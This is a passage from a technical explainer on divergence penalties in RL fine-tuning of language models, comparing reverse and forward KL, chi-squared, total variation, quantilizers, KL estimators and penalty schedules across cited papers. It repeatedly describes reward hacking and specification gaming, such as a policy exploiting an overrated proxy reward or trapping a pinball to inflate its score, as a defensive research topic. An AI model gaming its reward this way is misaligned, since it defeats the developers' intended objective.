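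Staying near human behaviour also has a drawback. Another reply to the forum post argued that people can recognise a good outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty of this kind could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic.

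Later work has obtained related guarantees in other ways. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can make permanent mistakes and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. It proves that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero, assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The bound on how far the agent's average reward falls short of the mentor's shrinks slowly when states have many dimensions. Halving it takes about 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten.

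*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers can run today. The method draws an output from one of several models and is likely to keep it only if enough of the others give it a similar probability. After R failed attempts, it returns nothing. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where s is the number of models the developers assume to be safe.

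In a test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, picking a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no unsafe images on 30 prompts. It returned nothing for 37% of the prompts at R = 1 and always returned an image at R = 4. Long texts are harder, because even two safe language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the method then mostly abstains. Consensus sampling also filters outputs rather than training a policy, so the experiment does not show how well such a consensus would work as an anchor.

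### Capping how much likelier an action can become

A different response is to keep the imperfect reference and replace the KL penalty with a stricter limit. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

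Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q

In the earlier example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 5. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of B and C, so the quantilizer gives B 99% of the time and C 1%. Its KL from the reference is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy limited only by a KL of 2.3 nats could give C 43% of the time.

The cap limits harm even if nobody can say in advance what the harm is. If the reference causes an average hidden harm of 0.01, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 0.1 on average. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilizers optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference.

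The cap also makes Theorem 1 less of a concern. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to the reward-maximising behaviour. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole trajectories raises this to at most one in 100,000, whereas a KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow about 20%. But the quantilizer still inherits any error in the reference, so it can do something the demonstrators would never do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from.

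Applying a quantilizer to each step separately weakens the protection. With q = 0.1, each choice can make an action 10 times as likely as under the reference, so a particular sequence of ten actions can be 10 billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps, under an assumption about how costs combine, and gives an efficient algorithm.

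*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks using human demonstrations. In one, a pinball game, a player could raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalised. On all three tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on pinball and on driving a car up a hill.

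The guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can *underestimate* the true reward, and Pinball was the only one of the three tasks that had one. Carey's quantilizers also had to learn from samples of the demonstrators' behaviour, so they still had the original problem of an imperfect imitation.

A cap also limits useful unusual actions as much as harmful ones. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer solves it at most once in 100,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that this general approach of optimising less strongly will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning equally.

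## Which measure of distance should be penalised?

Reverse KL grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, so training can make a one-in-a-million answer common for a modest penalty. Some other measures of distance penalise that change far more, and others barely penalise it. The choice of measure also affects how much of the reference's variety a model keeps. Some popular training code reports one measure but uses the gradient of another.

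### How fast each penalty grows

Let u = π(y)/π_ref(y), the number of times likelier an answer has become. Four common measures each average a different function of u over the reference's answers:

- reverse KL averages u · ln u
- chi-squared averages (u − 1)²
- total variation averages ½ · |u − 1|
- forward KL averages −ln u

Suppose the reference gives a particular answer one time in a million, and training raises that answer's probability and scales down all the others by the same factor. The table shows the resulting distance from the reference under each measure.

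| New probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Total variation | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Chi-squared grows with the ratio u itself. Total variation, which can never exceed 1, depends only on how much probability has moved, so its values would be almost the same if the answer had started with a probability of one in a billion.

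Forward KL also barely depends on how rare the answer is. Almost all of its 0.11 nats in the third row comes from the other answers becoming 10% less likely. It heavily penalises dropping answers that the reference gives. If the policy cuts an answer from 10% to 0.01%, the forward KL is 0.60 nats, while the reverse KL is only 0.10.

These differences affect which policy training produces. For each measure, the next table shows the policy that reaches an average reward of 0.77 with the smallest distance from the reference. It uses the earlier question with three answers, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 5.

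| Measure | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| chi-squared | 35% | 62% | 3% |
| reverse KL | 68% | 20% | 11% |
| forward KL | 76% | 10% | 13% |
| total variation | 77% | 9.9% | 13% |

Under chi-squared, most of the gain comes from B, which was already fairly common, whereas under the other measures most of it comes from C, which the reference almost never gave. Chi-squared therefore limits the harm if the reward model has overrated C, but it also limits the benefit if C is a brilliant answer.

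The formula for the chi-squared optimum explains the pattern. Setting the derivative to the same constant for every answer, as in the derivation for KL, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · ( 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(2β) )

where r̄ is the reference's average reward. (If this would make any probability negative, the optimum drops that answer and the constant r̄ shifts to compensate.) An answer's multiplier therefore rises in a straight line with its reward, whereas under reverse KL it rises exponentially.

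### How far a rare event can rise

The event bound for KL has a chi-squared counterpart. Let an event have probability q under the reference and p under the policy. Sorting all answers into those that contain the event and those that don't cannot increase the chi-squared divergence, and for two categories it is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Rearranging gives

p ≤ q + √( χ² · q(1 − q) )

For a one-in-a-million event and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the limit is 0.1%. For a KL of 1 nat it was 9.5%.

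That comparison overstates chi-squared's advantage, because a chi-squared of 1 and a KL of 1 nat are not the same distance. For very small changes, chi-squared is about twice the KL, and for large ones it can be thousands of times greater. A fairer comparison sets both limits to allow the same harmless change. Suppose the reference uses two harmless phrasings equally often and developers want to let the policy use one of them 90% of the time. That change has a KL of 0.37 nats and a chi-squared of 0.64. With those limits, the probability of the one-in-a-million event can rise to 3.8% under KL and 0.08% under chi-squared, so chi-squared is still almost 50 times stricter.

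Chi-squared's advantage shrinks as answers get longer. Over independent choices, KL adds up, while 1 + χ² multiplies. Ten harmless shifts like the one above give a KL of 3.7 nats, which limits the event's probability to 31%, and a chi-squared of about 140, which limits it to 1.2%. With 28 shifts, chi-squared exceeds a million and its bound allows any probability, while the KL bound is still 78%. A long answer that differs from the reference in many small ways can therefore have a very large chi-squared divergence without containing anything strange.

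Chi-squared closes part of the gap that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed errors. The inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem limits the gain in proxy reward to σ · √χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference. So if σ is finite, a small chi-squared means a small gain. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed but has a σ of about 0.87. A model that gives errors above one million a total probability of 0.1% has a KL of only 0.03 nats, yet its average reward is more than 1,000 higher than the reference's. Its chi-squared is a trillion, so a chi-squared penalty would heavily penalise this change. If the errors have infinite variance, the inequality gives no limit.

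### Why total variation protects so little

Cohen and colleagues considered whether KL was the wrong measure for keeping a policy close to trusted behaviour, and concluded that other measures are much worse. Their Theorem 2 concerns the policy that earns the most reward within a fixed total variation distance of the reference. That policy gives an action a higher probability than the reference does only if the action maximises expected reward from that point on.

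The reason is that, for a single choice, moving 1% of probability onto any action adds the same amount to the total variation. A policy that moves probability onto a second-best action could therefore get more reward at the same distance by moving it onto the best one instead. With a limit of 0.1 in the three-answer example, the best policy takes 10 percentage points from A and gives them all to C, which rises from 0.1% to 10.1%. It would do the same even if the reference never gave C.

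This is dangerous in the case that worries Cohen and colleagues, where the actions that maximise the measured reward are harmful. The result holds even if the reference is the trusted demonstrators themselves rather than an imitation of them. By contrast, a finite reverse KL or chi-squared divergence rules out anything the reference gives zero probability.

A total variation limit bounds how much harm a policy can add on average. If the worst possible harm is H, a policy within a distance of 0.01 from the reference causes at most 0.01 · H more harm on average than the reference does. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a rude reply, but not when it is a catastrophe.

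Forward KL has the same weakness, though Cohen and colleagues don't discuss it. A policy that puts 10% of its probability on something the reference never does, and scales down everything else, has a forward KL of only 0.11 nats. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) recommends forward KL because it lets a model explore high-reward solutions that the reference is unlikely to find, where reverse KL would hold it back. But forward KL also lets the model explore unlikely ways of cheating.

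### Evidence for chi-squared

The earlier chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a chi-squared penalty, and it is the most direct comparison of chi-squared and KL on a language model. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| reference | 16.37 |
| proxy, no penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
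| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The difference of 0.13 between them is half the spread of the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared gives a better average result, though the chi-squared runs varied less. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths, which matters more in practice.

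On their control tasks, chi-squared scored higher than KL in seven of the twelve comparisons in the earlier table, and KL scored higher in five. Chi-squared was ahead on all four tasks when the penalty covered states with actions, the case in their theorem, but KL was ahead on three of four when it covered per-step actions. Many of the gaps were smaller than the spread between runs. The choice of what the penalty covered therefore mattered more than the choice between these two divergences.

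Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make a theoretical case for a chi-squared penalty in *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. It treats β · ln u as the reward the policy implicitly assigns to an answer, and adjusts the policy until preferred answers have higher implicit rewards than rejected ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in DPO is too weak to prevent overfitting to a limited set of comparisons. Their alternative, χPO, replaces ln u with u + ln u, which changes one line of the algorithm.

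The extra u lets χPO produce the same implicit reward gap with a smaller departure from the reference. Suppose fitting the data requires a gap of 5β between two answers, and the rejected answer keeps its reference probability. DPO has to make the preferred answer e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as it is under the reference. χPO has to raise u + ln u from 1 to 6, which makes the preferred answer only about 4.5 times as likely.

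χPO's guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy developers might have wanted. With n comparisons in the data, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's average value of u, which equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference. The data need to cover only that one good policy. This property is called *single-policy concentrability* and is the usual standard for learning from a fixed dataset. Weaker guarantees require the data to cover every policy that training might choose, including the bad ones.

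The proof assumes that the probability of a person choosing one response over another is a fixed logistic function of the difference in their true rewards, that rewards are bounded, and that the network can represent the ideal penalised policy. Real preference data violate at least the first assumption to some degree, because annotators disagree and make mistakes. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to data in which some labels are corrupted or deliberately randomised for privacy. It does this by replacing χPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error on the predicted probability of each preference.

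### Forward KL and variety

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often makes a model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, because the model learns to repeat one approach. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this decline to reverse KL, since a model can stay close to the reference in reverse KL while abandoning most of the reference's solutions.

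Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries in SQL. The baseline was GRPO with no penalty. GRPO is a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. They compared this baseline with penalties based on reverse KL, forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded. They tested the models on similar SQL questions, a second SQL benchmark, and mathematics, which was not part of the training. The figures are percentages of questions solved.

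| Training | SQL, one attempt | SQL, 16 attempts | Second SQL test, 16 attempts | Maths, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Reverse KL did as well as forward KL on the SQL questions most like the training data. On the other tests, reverse KL did no better than no penalty, and sometimes worse, while forward KL preserved the model's mathematical ability.

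Forward KL preserves old solutions because reducing it means raising the policy's probability of answers sampled from the reference. This is ordinary imitation training on the old model's outputs. Developers can collect those outputs once, before training, and don't need to run the reference model again. InstructGPT's training used a similar principle when it mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning.

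However, the experiment varied which questions were penalised as well as the divergence. The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties applied only to questions that the original model had answered correctly at least six times out of eight. The other questions had no penalty, which left the model free to find new solutions. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to every question, success within 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, above the original model's 75.0%, but accuracy on one attempt fell to 57.4%, below the unpenalised model's accuracy. So the choice of divergence can trade accuracy for variety, and much of the apparent success in avoiding this trade-off came from penalising only some questions.

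Forward KL doesn't prevent a model from settling on a single approach if the penalty is weak. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a forward KL penalty:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(c − r(y))

where the constant c is just large enough to make the probabilities add up to 1, and always exceeds the highest reward. If the best strategy has a reference probability of q and beats every other by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β(1 − q)/Δ. As β shrinks, so does their share.

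The probability of the other strategies shrinks much more slowly under forward KL than under reverse KL. Suppose the best strategy starts at 1% and all the others earn Δ less. Its probability exceeds 99% once Δ reaches 9.2β under reverse KL, compared with 99β under forward KL.

The slow decline also preserves behaviour that developers want to remove. In the earlier example of a bad answer with a reward 10 points below the rest, reverse KL at β = 1 cut the answer's frequency from 1% to about one in two million. Forward KL at β = 1 cuts it only to about one in 1,100. A β of 1 isn't strictly comparable between the two penalties, but doubling the reward gap would cut the bad answer's probability by another factor of 22,000 under reverse KL and only about halve it under forward KL.

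Some researchers avoid this by keeping the policy close to a different target, which consists of the reference's correct answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reverse KL cannot measure the distance to such a target. The divergence is infinite because a language model always gives some tiny probability to wrong answers, which have zero probability under the target. The forward KL from the target to the policy is finite, and reducing it encourages the policy to cover all the correct answers without encouraging it to reproduce the reference's wrong ones.

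*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains models towards a target of this kind using *α-divergences*, a family that runs from forward KL to reverse KL as α goes from 0 to 1. Training near the forward end keeps more of the original variety but leaves more probability on wrong answers. Li and colleagues also tested α-divergences, but in their convention a larger α is closer to forward KL, so the same α may mean nearly the opposite in different papers.

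### When the code penalises something else

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and how they use the estimate can change which measure they penalise. Writing w = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled answer or token, three estimators are in common use:

k1 = −ln w

k2 = ½ · (ln w)²

k3 = w − 1 − ln w

k1 is the log-ratio from the earlier sections. It averages to the reverse KL but varies a lot from sample to sample. k3 has the same average as k1 because the average of w is 1. k3 became popular because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1. The average of k2 only approximates the KL.

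In the first section's example, the reference gave a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the policy gave each answer half the time.

| Estimator | Flattering answer | Plain answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The true reverse KL is 0.51 nats, and k3 appears to estimate it best. But training uses the penalty's gradient, the direction in which the penalty increases as the weights change, rather than its value, and a good estimate of the value can have a bad gradient.

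A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT did, and let reinforcement learning make penalised answers less likely. Or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate its formula directly, as GRPO does. Direct differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it leaves out the part of the true gradient that comes from the policy changing which answers it samples.

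To see what remains, write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. Because probabilities always sum to 1, the average of ∇ln π over the policy's own samples is zero. The true gradient of the reverse KL follows from the product rule:

∇ Σ π · ln(π/π_ref) = Σ ∇π · ( ln(π/π_ref) + 1 ) = E[ ln(π/π_ref) · ∇ln π ]

The gradients of the three estimators, averaged over fresh samples from the policy, are

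k1: E[ ∇ln π ] = 0

k2: E[ ln(π/π_ref) · ∇ln π ] = the gradient of reverse KL

k3: E[ (1 − w) · ∇ln π ] = −Σ π_ref · ∇ln π = the gradient of forward KL

When k1 is added to the loss, the reference drops out of the gradient because π_ref doesn't depend on the weights being trained. The penalty's average gradient is then zero, whatever its strength. For k3, the gradient contains the ratio w = π_ref/π, and multiplying w by π turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference. A program that adds k3 to the loss can therefore report an accurate reverse KL while training the model to reduce forward KL.

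In the example, as the probability of flattery rises from 50%, the true reverse KL increases at 2.2 nats per unit of probability and the forward KL at 1.6. The average gradient is 0 for k1, 2.2 for k2, which matches the reverse KL, and 1.6 for k3, which matches the forward KL.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare how hard each penalty pushes on a sampled answer. The push is ln u with k2 and 1 − 1/u with k3. If an answer has become 1,000 times likelier than under the reference, k2 pushes it back down with a strength of 6.9, and k3 with just under 1. If it has become 1,000 times rarer, k2 pushes it back up with a strength of 6.9, and k3 with 999. So k3 in the loss is weak against newly common answers, which is where reward hacking appears, and occasionally produces huge updates for answers that have become rare.

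### What happened in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, with penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | correct reverse KL gradient; stable, with the best results | zero average gradient; unstable in several runs |
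| k3 | wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse at every strength | forward KL gradient for each token; stable |

Apart from noise, k3 in the reward causes collapse because it penalises answers that the policy already gives too rarely. Suppose the reference gives an answer 10% of the time and the policy has drifted down to 1%. Then w is 10 and k3 is 6.7, so the program subtracts 6.7β from the reward for that answer. For the remaining answers, k3 is only 0.004. The penalty therefore makes the neglected answer even rarer, whereas k3 in the loss would make it more common again.

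When k1 is in the loss, its gradient averages zero but still adds random noise to each update, which Shah and colleagues suggest is the likely cause of the instability. The noise isn't always harmful, though. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and β = 0.5, training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. In their comparison of k2 and k3 in the loss, both limited the model's drift from the reference, but k2 kept the model closer, preserved slightly more randomness in its outputs and gave steadier rewards.

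In the comparison by Shah and colleagues, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. For the Qwen model, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not part of the training. For the Llama model, the averages were 16% and 4%. Some of the improvement may come from a difference in the penalty's effective strength rather than from having the correct gradient, because both methods did better at lower β and the same β doesn't hold the model equally tightly under each.

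The two positions also differ in whether the penalty on a token reflects the divergence of later tokens. With k1 in the reward, the gradient for each token includes the log-ratios of all the tokens that follow. If a harmless-looking word leads the model into a passage that the reference is very unlikely to produce, the penalty discourages the word as well as the passage. An estimator applied to each token in the loss penalises only that token's own divergence, which is another form of the per-step problem described in the earlier section on trajectories.

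Researchers disagree about which version is better. Shah and colleagues recommend the one that looks ahead. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the token-by-token version for reasoning and agents, because long chains of thought make the look-ahead penalty large and noisy, while the rewards in these tasks are reliable. In their tests of a model that answers questions with a search engine, a method with a look-ahead penalty averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But they compared two complete training methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. For developers who want a penalty to limit how far whole answers move, and not just to keep training stable, the look-ahead version matches the objective.

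All these gradient results require samples from the current policy, but large training systems often learn from answers that a slightly older version generated. The usual correction weights each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Liu and colleagues note that code with the penalty in the loss commonly omits this weight. In Shah and colleagues' tests with samples from an older policy, the same two configurations remained stable, while training without a penalty became unstable.

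### Repairing the estimate

Zhang and Ba make the value and the gradient agree by multiplying the estimator by π(y) divided by a frozen copy of π(y). This ratio always equals 1, so the value doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio restores the missing part of the gradient. With this factor, k3 has the gradient of reverse KL.

*Top-k KL* reduces the noise in the sampled estimators. At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and the sampled estimators use only one of these probabilities. Summing over all the tokens would give the exact divergence for that position but takes too much memory. For a 1,000-token answer and a vocabulary of 150,000, the program would have to store 150 million numbers for each model. Top-k KL computes the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and draws one sample to represent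 the rest. With k = 32, it stores about 32,000 numbers and still has the correct average value and gradient.

The simplest version of the combination for reverse KL needs one correction, because its gradient also contains an unintended component that moves probability from the top tokens to the rest. Zhang and Ba remove this component by adding a term whose value is zero and whose gradient cancels it. They also tried keeping the component as a bonus for randomness.

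The table gives the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven question-answering tests with a search engine. In every row after the first, the reference moves slowly instead of staying fixed.

| Penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| k3 in the loss, fixed reference | 31.2% |
| k3 in the loss | 34.8% |
| top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| top-k reverse KL with the push towards randomness | 42.5% |
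| top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

Top-k forward KL and k3 in the loss penalise the same measure on average, so the gain from 34.8% with k3 to 42.3% with top-k comes from a less noisy gradient. That gain is larger than the gap between the two directions of KL, a gap that disappears when some extra randomness is added to the reverse version.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on mathematics. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reverse KL worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random. Both results fit the explanation that this extra randomness helps when the model still has to discover a good strategy, such as how to search, and hurts when it needs to carry out a known one precisely. Neither experiment tested whether the direction of the KL penalty affects reward hacking, since their rewards came from checking answers.

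Zhang's least-squares method avoids estimating the KL gradient by fitting the condition that holds at the KL optimum, where β · ln(π/π_ref) equals the reward minus a constant for every answer. If all rewards are zero, the loss is exactly β times k2. When rewards are nonzero, the loss is a squared log-ratio between the policy and the optimal policy instead of the reference.

Zhang designed the method for agents. Their episodes can last minutes and end at unpredictable times, so much of the data comes from outdated versions of the policy. The reference here is whichever version produced the data. The gradient of the penalised objective multiplies each sample by its new probability divided by its old one, and these ratios become extreme as the policy changes. The least-squares regression omits the ratio. If an answer is now 20 times as likely as when the old policy generated it, it has 20 times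 the weight in the ordinary gradient but the same weight as any other answer in the regression.

Dropping the ratio makes training steadier, but the average is then over the old policy's answers. When the one-in-a-million answer rises to 10%, k2 averages 6.6 over the new policy's samples but 0.006 over the old policy's, because the old policy almost never produces that answer. The regression therefore depends on collecting new data often enough to catch such changes. Like the clipping in PPO, the method limits how far the model moves in each round of training, not its total distance from the original model, because the reference moves with the data.

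Zhang also examines an approximation that needs less computation because it merges all but the K most likely tokens into a single category. The result is lower than the true KL by exactly the divergence inside the merged category. Suppose the merged tokens have a total probability of 1% under both models, but the trained model puts all of it on a single token that had only a thousandth of it under the reference. The reverse KL at that position is 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 0.07 nats, but the merged estimate is zero. Including the sampled token, as Zhang and Ba do, corrects this underestimate on average. They found that leaving it out barely changed accuracy (42.2% against 42.3%), but accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal a rare token that had become 1,000 times as likely.

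## How strong should the penalty be, when should it apply, and against which reference?

After choosing a distance measure, developers have to set the penalty's strength, decide when it applies and pick the reference. These choices depend largely on when training is likely to go wrong. A flawed reward often causes problems late, after the policy has found a way to exploit it, while a model can pick up an unwanted habit from the training data within the first hundred steps.

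### A constant, a target or a budget

The simplest option is to keep β constant throughout training. This sets how many points of reward the model loses for each nat of distance from the reference, but not how far it moves. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. The original form of GRPO divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, this puts correct and incorrect answers 2 points apart. If only 1 is correct, they are 4.1 points apart, so the same β is about half as strong relative to the rewards on the harder question.

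One constant can be too strong early in training and too weak later. Suppose the policy can first gain 0.1 points from a change of style with a KL of 0.4 nats, and later 10 points from a hack with a KL of 7 nats. With β = 0.5, the penalty for the full change of style is 0.2 points, which is more than the gain, while the penalty for the hack is 3.5 points, which is less than the gain. Allowing the full change of style requires a β below 0.25, but blocking the hack requires one above 1.43. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem with their silent teacher, and in the gridworld test of penalty strengths, often no constant worked.

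*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* chose a target KL instead and let a controller adjust β. Lambert gives the rule in *Lecture 10*:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The controller changes the penalty strength β by at most 2% per update, so β needs at least 35 updates to double. Each change builds on the last, so β keeps adjusting until the KL reaches the target, like the integral term in a feedback controller. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. But the controller also lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, which pushes the policy further from the reference even if the extra distance brings only reward hacking.

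Training can also become unstable when a controller adjusts the penalty's strength. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024) tested an automatically tuned KL penalty on simulated control tasks. In a kitchen task, the reference policy had very little randomness in some states, so small departures from it produced a very large KL and training became unstable.

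A hard budget, such as the 20 nats per episode that Cohen and colleagues built into their network, caps the policy's distance from the reference whatever the reward. The policy can still use the whole budget on one strange behaviour.

The earlier question with three answers shows how the methods differ. At β = 0.7, the optimal policy gives the rare answer C 49% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 2.8 nats. Suppose C's reward doubles from 5 to 10.

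| Method | Share of C | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| constant β = 0.7 | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| controller with a target of 2.8 nats | can overshoot, then returns to about 50% as β doubles | can overshoot, then returns to 2.8 |
| budget of 2.8 nats | about 50% throughout | never above 2.8 |

The budget limits the damage best if C is a hack, but if C is an excellent answer, both the budget and the controller keep the policy from giving it more than about half the time.

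Lambert reports that developers have mostly gone back to a small constant β or dropped the penalty. One open training library now uses a constant of 0.05, and another has deleted its controller.

### Is a penalty needed when a program checks the answers?

When a program checks each answer, there is no reward model to exploit. DAPO, a widely used 2025 variant of GRPO, removes the KL penalty (Huang, Wu and colleagues, *ARMOR*, 2026).

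One argument for removing the penalty is that learning to reason can require a large change in behaviour. Suppose the starting model writes long solutions that check their own steps once in 10,000 answers. Making such solutions the norm takes a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats from the starting model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.92 points, almost as much as the 1 point for a correct answer. At β = 0.001 it is 0.009 points, so it barely restrains the change, and developers may decide it isn't worth running a reference model. Lambert also argues that checked rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. He shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed, while its KL rose for a time and then fluctuated.

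The main argument for keeping the penalty is that without it the objective makes no reference to the starting model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out. Every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score, including one that produces only one solution to each problem and one that can no longer do any other task. Checkers also make mistakes. For example, code can pass every test without doing what the user wanted, in which case the reward is only a proxy.

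The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL penalty of strength 0.04 made GRPO collapse when the reward came only at the end of an episode, and errors increased as training went on. This shows that a penalty can stabilise training, but it doesn't show that the starting model is the right reference, because those models were trained from scratch and the reference was the policy that had generated the data. For TMax, an agent that works in a command-line terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe.

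### What developers of open models report

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has kept the penalty but made it weak. For R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, Huang and colleagues cite a β of 0.001 and a reference that was updated periodically during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics.

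*DeepSeek-V3.2* also limits drift from the slightly older policy that generated the training data. Training excludes any answer that scored below its group's average and is now much less likely than it was under the old policy. The report's reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and mistakes it is now unlikely to make can destabilise training.

Accounts differ on whether Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models with a KL penalty. Lambert states that the recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Xu, Lu and colleagues report that Moonshot trained K1.5 and K2 with *policy mirror descent*, which in its standard form repeatedly solves a KL-penalised problem with the latest policy as the reference. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, which reproduces the Kimi algorithm, also treats it as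 regularisation. The accounts are compatible if Lambert means a fixed reference, because mirror descent limits how far the policy moves in each round but does not pull it back to where it started.

Lambert's list of 2026 recipes without a penalty includes GLM-5, another Chinese model, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. He argues that tool use has changed the main problem. Agents take 20 or more turns, training often uses answers from older versions of the model, and the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. In TMax, instability was absent below 5 turns and grew beyond 10. Several recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them.

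KL also has a new role in recent models, as the main objective for training a model to approach a stronger one. DeepSeek reports that it built V4 by first training separate specialists with GRPO and then merging them into one model by *on-policy distillation*. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes this as a common recipe. The final model writes its own answers, and training reduces the reverse KL from that model to a specialist, which serves as the reference.

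Less is known about closed models. The UK AI Security Institute noted in June 2026 that it is not public knowledge whether the leading laboratories use KL penalties.

### Why a moving reference sets no lasting limit

| Reference | What the penalty discourages | Limit on total KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | any departure from the original behaviour | at the optimum, the gain in reward divided by β |
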